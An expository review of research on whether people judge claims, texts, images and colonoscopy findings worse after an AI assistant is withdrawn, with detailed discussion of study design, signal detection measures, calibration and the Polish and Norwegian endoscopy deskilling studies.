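Trattner sorts the test claims by *transfer distance*. For someone who practised on the sports drink, a near-transfer claim might concern a protein bar tested only on athletes, which shares the same field, kind of evidence and flaw. An intermediate claim stays within health but needs a different kind of evidence. A far-transfer claim needs the same check in another field, as with the reading app for adults that researchers had tested only on children. A person could do well on near-transfer claims and fail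 far-transfer ones, so an average over all three types can hide what was learned.

It also matters whether the test tells the judge what to check. It can include the question "Does this trial cover the people the claim is about?", or it can present only the claim and record whether the judge thinks to ask. The second version is closer to judging outside an experiment, where nobody tells the judge which check to apply. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, for training that teaches people to spot manipulative language. Plenty of evidence shows that trained people recognise the techniques when asked directly, but it is less clear that they notice them unprompted while scrolling.

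The claims for each phase should be equally hard, but matching them in advance is difficult. Rotating the sets is safer. One quarter of the participants gets set A at baseline and set D at the end, another quarter gets B first and A last, and so on. If everyone takes the same final set and it is 5 points harder than the baseline set, every group will seem to have lost 5 points of skill. This wouldn't affect the ETE, which compares groups on the same claims, but researchers couldn't tell whether a group had improved or declined since the start. Researchers also have to check that the new claims aren't paraphrases of practised ones.

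The result of a test can depend on how long it is delayed. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested different people at different times after brief training against misinformation. Some played *Bad News*, a game in which players learn the tricks of fake news by producing it. Immediately after the game, players rated misleading posts as less reliable than a control group did, by 0.78 standard deviations. After about nine days, the difference was 0.24 and no longer statistically significant. A written warning about climate misinformation lasted longer, with effects of 0.74 immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29.

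Those experiments involved no AI, and they measured ratings of misleading posts and beliefs about climate science, not discernment. Even so, a single test at nine days, well within the period Trattner suggests, would have made the game look nearly useless and the written warning fairly effective. Two delayed tests give some idea of how fast an effect declines, though each extra session costs money and gives participants another chance to drop out.

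Researchers also have to decide what judges may use in an "unaided" test. If judges may search the web, the test measures how well they find and weigh evidence. If they get a card summarising the evidence, it measures only how well they weigh it. With neither, it mostly measures what they already know about the topic. Trattner allows ordinary search as long as it doesn't include an equivalent AI aid, and suggests providing a controlled browser or recording what people look up. This restriction is harder to enforce now that search engines often put an AI-written answer above the results.

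The assistant used for practice should probably make some mistakes. If it is always right, deference doesn't show up in the scores, and the TRC will be too high. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone and copies every verdict gains 35 points from a perfect assistant, but only 20 from one that is right 85% of the time. Errors may also change what people learn. Trattner cites evidence that people who have seen an automated aid fail check it more than people who have only heard that it can fail, a finding he builds into his later Verification Learning Theory. But an assistant with a realistic error rate makes few mistakes. With 20 practice claims and an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each participant sees only two wrong verdicts, so a study needs many people or many claims to measure overreliance.

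### What people do when the help disappears

A low score just after the assistant is withdrawn can have causes other than lack of skill. The person may be tired or annoyed, or may see no reason to do by hand what took seconds with the assistant.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension in which one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar during practice. The researchers told this group that it would have the assistant for some of the problems, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. Everyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

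On the reading questions, which are the closest of the three tasks to judging claims, people who had used the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%. The control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Among attempted questions only, the scores are roughly 83% and 90%, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to about 7. Nearly half of the original gap may therefore come from people not trying, but skipping explains none of it if they would have got those questions wrong anyway.

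Part of the disruption could come from the screen changing. In the second and third experiments, the control group therefore also had a sidebar, with worked solutions or test-taking tips, and lost it before the final problems. This is a sensible precaution, but losing tips is surely less irritating than losing an AI that answers every question. Fatigue, by contrast, probably favored the AI group, since the control group had done all the earlier problems alone.

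Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder than before. They tested people only immediately after removal, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Annoyance at losing a sidebar would presumably fade by the following week, which is another reason to give the delayed test more weight than the probe. Researchers could also announce the removal in advance, or pay a random half of the participants for each correct answer. If the gap closed among those paid for correct answers, lack of effort would be the more likely explanation.

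Effort is also worth measuring, because a reviewer who knows how to check a trial but no longer bothers will miss the same errors as one who never learned. Trattner recommends recording how long people spend, how much they search and how often they give up, alongside their accuracy. For some jobs, these measures may matter more than what a person can do when paid to concentrate. He also advises against removing an assistant during real high-stakes decisions in which people would normally be entitled to it. Tests can use a simulation or a set of old cases instead.

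### The people who don't come back

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ by the time of the delayed test. Suppose 20 of 100 people in the active-practice group quit before that test because checking claims by hand is tedious. If those 20 would have scored 50% and the other 80 score 70%, the group's average will be 70% instead of 66%. An AI group of identical ability that lost nobody would score 66%, so AI assistance would appear to have lowered scores by 4 points. Trattner's protocol aims to detect an effect of about that size.

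The researchers' own exclusions can cause the same problem. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants had to solve at least three of the 12 practice problems to stay in the analysis. People with the assistant could do this by copying, so 185 of 191 remained, compared with 120 of 163 in the control group. The rule removed more weak participants from the control group, which then did 17 points better on the final problems. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a test given before practice, and lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The control group's lead fell to 6 points. Other details also changed, so the exclusions may not explain the whole drop, but the second result is much more trustworthy.

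Trattner advises researchers to set their rules for exclusions and dropout in advance and to recruit about a quarter more people than they need. The extra recruits keep the sample large enough, but they don't correct the bias that arises if the kind of practice affects who drops out. A study should therefore also compare the baseline scores of those who left each group.

### When is no difference really no difference?

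In the 70-70-60 example, the AI group and the active-practice group scored the same. A real study would have found a small difference with a margin of error, and researchers often report such a result as "no effect" if it isn't statistically significant. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can mean that the groups are alike, or that the study was too small or too noisy to tell them apart.

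*Equivalence testing* separates the two cases. The researchers first choose a margin within which they would ignore a difference, say 5 points in either direction. They then test the hypothesis that the AI group is at least 5 points better and the hypothesis that it is at least 5 points worse. If they can reject both, they conclude that the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual significance threshold, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. Trattner takes the method from Lakens's *Equivalence Tests* (2017).

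Suppose that scores on a 25-claim test have a standard deviation of 14 points, about what chance and moderate differences in skill would produce together, and that the AI group averages 1 point higher. With 40 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from about −4 to +6. The difference isn't significant, but the result doesn't show that the groups are equivalent either, because an advantage of 6 points remains possible. With 400 people in each group, the interval runs from about −0.6 to +2.6, and the researchers can rule out any difference as large as 5 points. Trattner estimates that detecting a difference of 3 to 5 points would take 20 to 30 test claims and several hundred people per group, or about 1,200 to 2,000 people in all.

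Researchers also have to defend the choice of 5 points. A 5-point loss may be trivial for people deciding which drink to buy, but it means 50 more mistakes when reviewers judge a thousand safety reports. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing these limits, and ask researchers to state and justify them openly.

### Catching more by suspecting more

Accuracy can also mislead if the judge becomes more suspicious. Suppose that before practice, a judge flags 60% of false claims and 30% of true ones as false. Afterwards, she flags 80% of false claims and 55% of true ones. A test made up only of false claims would show a 20-point improvement, even though she has mostly become more willing to call claims false.

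*Signal detection theory* treats these as separate changes. As Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) describe it in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, each item leaves an impression of how true it seems. False items seem less true on average, but the impressions overlap, so no cut-off sorts the items perfectly. The cut-off a person chooses is the *criterion*. Discernment is how far apart the person's impressions of true and false items are, wherever the criterion lies.

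A common measure of that distance is *d′* ("d-prime"). When the task is to flag falsehoods, the *hit rate* is the share of false claims flagged and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims flagged. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell true from false at all.

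Before practice, the woman's d′ is z(60%) − z(30%) = 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. Afterwards it is z(80%) − z(55%) = 0.842 − 0.126, or about 0.72. She catches more falsehoods but tells true from false slightly less well. On a test with equal numbers of each, her accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5%.

The consequences are worse where most claims are true. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, she would previously have caught 60 of them and wrongly flagged 270 true claims. Now she would catch 80 and wrongly flag 495. That might be acceptable if a single missed falsehood could kill someone and a second reviewer checks everything she flags. But an employer could have got the same change without training, by telling her to be more suspicious.

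Many misinformation researchers ask for ratings on a scale instead of a yes or no, and define discernment as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Trattner lists this as an option. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that this score also depends on how people use the scale. They modelled people who could tell true from false equally well but used a seven-point scale differently. The difference was 1.00 for those who spread their ratings over the scale and 2.18 for those who mostly gave ones and sevens. An assistant that only taught people to give more extreme ratings could therefore appear to double their discernment.

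Their alternative is the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every cut-off on the scale. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment. It varied by only 0.019 across the modelled ways of using the scale.

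The result for the game *Bad News* depended on the choice of score. In one study of about 1,200 players, ratings of both fake and true posts fell after the game, but ratings of fake posts fell more, which the original researchers interpreted as better discernment. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the area under the curve barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83, while players became more inclined to call any post false. But the test contained seven fake posts and only two true ones, so we can't learn much from it about how the players treated true news in general, whichever score we use.

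Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found the same pattern across five studies of such games when the true and fake items were comparable. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports it in a new experiment. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied signal detection to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. The larger body of data deserves more weight, but even researchers using a good measure can still disagree about which studies to combine and how.

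*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that a single set of brief tips helped people spot AI-generated images without making them doubt real ones. In an earlier experiment by Chen and others, people who saw such guidance repeatedly became more likely to call any image AI-generated. Someone who uses a fact-checking assistant every day also gets repeated exposure and may become more suspicious in the same way, so a withdrawal test needs enough true claims to detect this.

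d′ and the ROC curve both divide claims into two kinds, so neither has an obvious place for the sports drink claim, where the right answer was to withhold judgement. One solution is to ask whether the evidence supports the claim, yes or no, which groups unproven claims with false ones. Another is to score the three answers (true, false and withhold judgement) separately, which gives more detail but needs more claims.

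### How sure were they?

If two people are right equally often, but one is sure of everything and the other knows which of their verdicts are doubtful, the second is more useful because a colleague can recheck the doubtful ones. Trattner therefore wants participants to state their confidence in each judgement. The match between confidence and accuracy is called *calibration*. When a well-calibrated judge is 80% sure of each verdict in a set, about 80% of those verdicts are right.

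The *Brier score* measures this by squaring, for each claim, the difference between the stated probability that the verdict is right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then averaging over all claims. Lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Each judge below is right on 70% of claims.

| Stated confidence | Share of verdicts right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on half the claims, 50% on the other half | 90% and 50% | 0.17 |
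| 70% on every claim | 70% | 0.21 |
| 95% on every claim | 70% | 0.27 |

The third judge scores worse than someone who always says 50%. If months of work with a fluent assistant turned people like the second judge into people like the third, accuracy would stay at 70% and only a measure of confidence would reveal the harm. A poor Brier score alone doesn't show whether people are overconfident or know less, because either makes it worse, so it should be reported alongside accuracy and discernment. The Brier score is also more informative once the assistant has gone, because people can no longer score well simply by trusting a model that is usually right.

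### A first attempt

In the revised protocol, Trattner summarises a study that he and his collaborators ran on health claims. They randomly assigned 552 US adults to an AI that gave its answer first, an AI that gave the evidence first, or practice with sources. Each person worked through ten claims, and the AI's verdicts were always correct. After a median of eight days, 474 people (86%) came back and judged 16 new claims, using cards that summarised the evidence but gave no AI answer.

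The probe didn't produce a usable TRC because both AI groups always judged four claims with the assistant first and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group. Losing the assistant probably explains much of these drops. But people may also have been more tired by the second set, which would exaggerate the effect of withdrawal, or better practised, which would hide some of it. Shuffling the claims didn't fix this, because the assisted set still came first. Randomising which trials had the assistant, as the protocol requires, would have avoided the problem.

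The delayed test didn't establish which kind of AI help was better. The odds of a correct answer in the evidence-first group were 0.79 times those in the answer-first group, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to just over 1. If the answer-first group got 65% right, the evidence-first group would get about 60%, with a plausible range of 54% to 65%. The result points against the idea that making people look at evidence first leaves them better judges, but it narrowly misses statistical significance. An equivalence test with limits of 5 points was also inconclusive.

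The study also could not show whether anyone's judgement had improved or declined. It had no group without additional practice, and everyone saw the same claims at each stage, so a change since the baseline might only mean that the later claims were harder or easier. The month-long study of news judgements has a similar weakness because it had no comparison group at all. Trattner's team wrote down a plan in advance but did not register it externally.

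Even a clear difference between the two AI groups would have been hard to explain, because the groups differed in when they saw the verdict, whether they first committed to an answer, whether they could revise it, and what feedback they received. Researchers would have to vary these one at a time to find out which of them matters.

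## What happened when people who had judged claims with AI were tested without it?

Only a few researchers have had people judge claims with an AI and later tested them on new claims without it. Most found no lasting benefit. One team also reported a loss, but its two measures of unaided judgement gave different results, and its study had no comparison group.

### A month of news checking

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the US and UK through three sessions, held at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. Each item was a headline with a picture, either real news or an AI-generated fake. In every session, people first judged four items alone, two of them fake. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot, in up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items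 alone. Each session therefore gave separate accuracy scores for before, with and after AI.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, searched Google for the headline, and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. People who started out wrong changed their verdict in 81% of conversations, and people who started out right kept theirs in 99%. Accuracy on the discussed items rose by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third, or about 21 on average.

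Unaided accuracy after AI use, however, fell by about 7.7 points every two weeks and was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the fall was on fake items. Accuracy before AI use was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but this difference was not statistically significant, and accuracy had been slightly higher in the middle session.

The abstract gives the two main figures as 21% and 15.3%, but both are percentage points. If someone judges 60% of items correctly alone, a gain of 21 points takes them to 81%, while a gain of 21% would take them to less than 73%. The 15.3 points are the fall between two tests, each taken straight after a session with the chatbot, according to MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* Conner-Simons, in the MIT article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, incorrectly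 describes a fall compared with "before the study started". The score people got before using the chatbot fell by less than half as much.

### What else could explain the fall?

Rani and colleagues consider the before-AI score the better measure of learning because people had last used the chatbot two weeks earlier. They suggest that the larger fall after AI use came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions. If so, people learned nothing measurable from a month with the chatbot, and most of the harm was temporary.

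However, chance could easily explain the difference between the two measures. The 95% interval for the before-AI change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so it includes a fall as large as the one after AI use. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 6 by a rough calculation from the published figures. The data are consistent with a brief drop after each use of the chatbot, but also with a single moderate decline that looked larger in one test than in the other by chance.

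Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group doing the same task without AI, so nobody knows whether the after-AI score would have fallen without the chatbot. People paid to judge similar headlines three times in a month may have tried less hard by the third session. This would most likely show in the after-AI test, because it came at the end of a 40-minute session with up to 36 exchanges. Ordinary tiredness would have lowered the after-AI score in the first session too, so it can explain the fall only if it got worse over the month, as it might well have if people grew bored.

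The choice of items could also have caused the fall. There were only 49 items, and each test used four, so each item was worth 25 points and the whole fall amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person. The statistical model allows for differences between people but not between items. Rani and colleagues don't report whether each item appeared equally often in every session. If it didn't, a few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could explain much of the fall.

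People got worse at spotting fakes, but their accuracy on real items hardly changed. If they had only become more trusting, they would also have got better at recognising real items. They therefore seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, not just readier to believe. However, the same pattern would appear if the fakes had become harder to spot.

The chatbot was also never wrong about the items people saw, because Rani and colleagues had removed the six it misjudged from a random selection of 55. The gain with AI would probably have been smaller with those six included, and without them the study can't show whether people would have followed a wrong verdict. People may also learn less from a perfect assistant than from one they know can make mistakes, a possibility Trattner calls the *accuracy paradox*.

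It's also possible that people learned something the test couldn't detect. The chatbot relied heavily on web search, but its instructions specified that the user couldn't look anything up. By the last session, one participant said the AI had taught them to check whether other outlets carried a story. That is good advice, but it couldn't help on the test, where people had only a headline and a picture. This might explain why nobody improved, but it doesn't explain a decline.

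Rani and colleagues also looked for signs of growing dependence in what people said. Expressions of agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month, but the count included words like "okay" and "sure", which may only mean that someone wants to move on. The researchers then sorted participants into five groups by how their written comments changed. Eighteen people came to believe that the AI had taught them something, but the researchers compare this belief with the decline in average accuracy rather than with those eighteen people's own scores. The grouping also seems unreliable, because the researchers use the same participant, who described being "fairly passive", as an example of both people who grew sceptical of the AI and people who grew dependent on it.

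So lost skill is one explanation among several. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that three sessions with a persuasive and accurate chatbot didn't make people noticeably better at judging news on their own.

### The reading experiment

The reading experiment by Liu and colleagues had a comparison group, which the news study lacked. The analysis covered 168 people, who each answered five questions with a sidebar and then three without it. On the final three, people whose sidebar had contained GPT-5 scored 76%, while those whose sidebar had contained only test-taking tips scored 89%.

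Each person answered three questions, so 13 points is a difference of about 0.4 of a question per person. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.1 to 0.7 standard deviations, so the true loss could be slight or fairly large. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because both experiments on fractions found a difference in the same direction, including the one with the sounder exclusions.

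These questions came from practice material for the SAT, the American university admissions test. Each gave two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and asked how the second writer would respond to the first. The texts contained everything needed for the answer. Readers had to work out what someone had argued rather than judge whether it was true, so they could get full marks while thinking the second writer was wrong.

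Some of the questions do come close to weighing evidence. In one, a team infers from the chemistry of old bones that a region had switched to growing maize. The right answer is that other diets could leave the same traces and the team hadn't done the tests to tell them apart. Someone judging a health claim ought to raise this sort of objection, but here the second text states it and the reader only has to recognise it among four options. For the sports drink, the man has to notice for himself that the trial included only athletes.

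In the reading experiment, people did worse within minutes of losing the assistant than others who had never had it, which makes a short slump after AI use more plausible. Rani and colleagues may have measured such a slump at the end of each session. But the whole reading experiment took about 13 minutes, and a slump that begins that quickly could also end quickly. A short slump also doesn't explain why people's scores straight after using the chatbot would fall from one session to the next.

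### Tests on claims, a week or more later

Two teams at the National University of Singapore that share several members have run larger experiments in which people judged claims. Each experiment had a comparison group and a delay before testing.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The false items were real photographs with misleading captions. One showed Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky, but the caption said he was meeting the prime minister of New Zealand. The researchers randomly assigned people to read unrelated news, links to sources or a written fact-check, or to talk to a chatbot.

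The chatbot was built to demonstrate a method by taking people through five steps: comparing the photograph with the caption, comparing the caption with the evidence, checking the source, considering the surrounding evidence, and summing up. It asked a question at each step and gave no verdict until the end. The researchers call the transfer of such a procedure to new claims *metalearning*.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group rated the items more accurately than the group that had read unrelated news, by 0.073 points on a five-point scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, everyone rated items again without help. Over that week, the chatbot group's accuracy fell by 0.100 points relative to the unrelated-news group (*p* = .09, short of the usual threshold for significance). Accuracy in the groups that had seen links or a written fact-check hardly changed relative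 to the unrelated-news group.

Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a real decline specific to the chatbot, and in India as mild harm to people's judgement of new claims. But it looks more as if a small benefit wore off than as if people ended up worse than they would have been without the chatbot. A group that starts 0.073 points ahead and loses 0.100 ends up about 0.03 behind, which is close to nothing on a five-point scale. This calculation is approximate because the two figures come from slightly different sets of people.

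The results by country are inconclusive. In India the decline appeared on both new and repeated items, in Singapore it appeared only on repeated items, and in the United States there was no consistent pattern. A formal test found no evidence that the countries differed. The researchers ran many comparisons, with different baselines and sets of items, and some would probably reach significance by chance.

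It is also unclear what the score measures. Jaidka and colleagues call it discernment, but the score averages how accurately people rated each item, so someone who doubts everything will do well if most items are false. The paper describes the six items as fake news in one place and as a mix of true and false in another.

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, separated old claims from new ones more cleanly. They built a fact-checking system, also called Althea, and randomly assigned 640 American adults to three groups. One group used the system to explore evidence and reach their own verdicts, one got a verdict with supporting evidence, and one read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people, who looked claims up themselves. Everyone judged whether each claim was supported, refuted or lacked enough evidence. About ten days later, they judged claims again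 without the system.

| Group | Right after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later | Share who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI evidence, no verdict | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| AI verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Own search (not randomised) | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% | 45.8% |

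On the claims they had already checked, people in both AI groups were still 8 or 9 points ahead of those who had read unrelated news, so some of the corrections had lasted. They had no lead on new claims, which means they had gained no measurable lasting skill at judging claims.

Churina and colleagues describe the first three groups as indistinguishable on new claims, but the groups could still differ. The published test results imply a standard error of about 4 points for each comparison, so for the group that got verdicts, the effect on new claims could be anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 7. The study does rule out that people kept anything close to the 25-point advantage they had with the system.

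People who had searched for themselves scored 77.1%. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is −16 points for one AI group and −18 for the other when measured against the searchers, but close to zero when measured against people who had read unrelated news. Churina and colleagues conclude that the help that most improves immediate accuracy is the least likely to teach people to check claims.

This group's results aren't enough to support that conclusion. The researchers didn't assign people to the group at random, and fewer than half came back. People who like checking claims, and are good at it, were probably more likely to return. Dropout alone could explain the whole result only if it was very selective. For the full group to average 61%, the people who left would have had to score about 48%, compared with 77% for those who stayed. But this group's second test also differed from the others, because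 it contained only new claims, while the other groups judged five old ones as well. The instructions in the first session allowed any tools people would normally use, which could include a chatbot. Oddly, the group also scored higher without tools than it had with the whole web available. The people who returned may have been better judges from the start, or some may have kept looking things up at home.

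It's still quite plausible that people learn more from doing their own searches than from reading an AI's findings. The study does little more than give a reason to test that with random assignment.

### Doubting more, or judging better?

One small study points in the opposite direction. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond AI* that 31 people who had used AI to assess social media posts about climate change kept some improvement in their reasoning afterwards. (This is not the Liu who led the reading experiment.) Participants rated three posts alone, three with AI help and three more alone, on a scale from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible). ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the help, which consisted of credibility ratings and explanations beside each post, and chatbots that participants could open to ask for more.

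The average rating was −1.20 at first, −2.29 with the AI and −1.98 after the researchers removed it. The last rating was significantly lower than the first, so people remained more sceptical than at the start.

All nine posts were misleading, because each paired a real scientific map from a credible institution with a headline that misrepresented it. A lower rating was therefore always better, so the data can't show whether people had learned to spot misleading headlines or to distrust posts in general. Liu, Wei and colleagues themselves decline to treat the extra scepticism as better calibration.

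The paper's claim about reasoning rests on the short explanations people wrote for each rating, which two coders sorted by type. People appealed to evidence more often with the AI than before, and kept doing so after it was gone, while they relied less on what they already knew. This is more encouraging than the ratings because it suggests people picked up a habit from the assistant. But people could mention evidence more often without weighing it correctly, for example by referring to the map in every explanation and misreading it each time.

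The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers report no delay before the final posts. They shuffled the posts within each phase but apparently not between phases, so the last three may have been less believable. Rating six climate posts and explaining each rating might also make people more careful with the next three. The result is compatible with some learning, but a study that included accurate posts and a group without AI could easily overturn it.

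### Gains from training

None of these experiments shows a clear improvement in how well people judged new claims. That isn't because such judgement can't be taught.

In the 2025 experiment *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and had to say which one a human had written. Those who were told immediately whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence began to match their accuracy more closely. Those who got no feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest.

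Training can help with images too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts who began no better than the general public improved after a brief course in telling AI-generated images from photographs. They also mistook fewer real photographs for fakes, so the course hadn't merely made them more suspicious. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that people who learned which visual flaws to look for became better at spotting fake faces, and that the improvement lasted beyond the training session. Training worked better when it covered the flaws of the system that had made the faces.

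Nobody in these training studies had practised with an assistant and then lost it, but the studies do show that people can improve at these tasks. Feedback alone may not explain the difference, because Rani and colleagues' participants also got a kind of feedback when the chatbot argued for the right answer on every item they discussed. But they discussed only twelve items in a month, and the chatbot's reasons were often specific to one story and would have been little help with the next.

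Gains that last for months are harder to find. Trattner notes that where researchers followed up on corrections, media-literacy training and similar measures, the effects faded within weeks or months. One encouraging exception is rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, which still helped people a year after they learned them in school lessons or from a podcast.

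## Do professionals judge worse without AI after working with it?

Most people in the experiments on claims were new to the task and used an AI for a few sessions at most. Professionals have years of skill to lose, and their mistakes can do serious harm. The best-known evidence about them comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel and judges from the video whether a patch of tissue is a growth that should be removed. One study found that experienced endoscopists detected fewer growths without AI after they had started working with it than before. Later studies have not found the same drop, and some trainees may have learned from the AI.

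### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them. As part of a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the system arrived with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

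The outcome was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell by 6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

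Unlike the accuracy scores in the experiments on claims, this rate is based on incomplete ground truth. A laboratory can confirm that a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, but nobody knows how many the doctor missed. The rate therefore depends on the patients as well as the doctor. Suppose 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma, which would mean the doctors found adenomas in 71% of the patients who had one. If only 31.5% of the later patients had one, equally good doctors would have had a rate of 22.4%.

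### What else changed that winter?

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists longer-term trends, seasonal effects and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced the AI. The centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors with fuller schedules may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors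 spent looking.

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more often men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But adjustment can only correct for differences the researchers recorded, and they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. On AI days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is 2.9 percentage points more than on AI-free days in the same months, but 3.1 points less than the same doctors found before they had AI. In randomised trials, this kind of AI has raised detection by about 8 points. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else made adenomas harder to find that winter, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues lean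 towards the first explanation. They suggest that the trials overstate AI's benefit because they compare it with the unaided performance of doctors whose skills regular AI use has weakened. Their data are too imprecise to test this, since the 2.9-point and 3.1-point differences each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors still did at least 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. If AI did cause the fall, a change in habits or attention is more likely than skill fading from disuse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI.

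Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, offer a more benign version of this idea. In their account, when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong.

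The researchers earlier told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In their December 2025 reply to the letters, they took a more cautious view, which fits the data better. They described the work as hypothesis-generating and said that clinical studies still had to determine whether the effect was real.

### After the AI has gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to a withdrawal test in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

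| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After it was removed, Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, found almost no change from before AI. Over half of the gain remained in the group's overall detection rate, but this is misleading because the mix of doctors changed. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. That change alone would have raised the group's rate to about 35.8%, even if each doctor's own rate had stayed the same as before AI.

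The experienced group didn't measurably decline. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, though the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish drop may therefore be temporary. Or the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small adenomas, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. The experienced Norwegians, whom the AI didn't help, may also have given it too little attention to become dependent on it.

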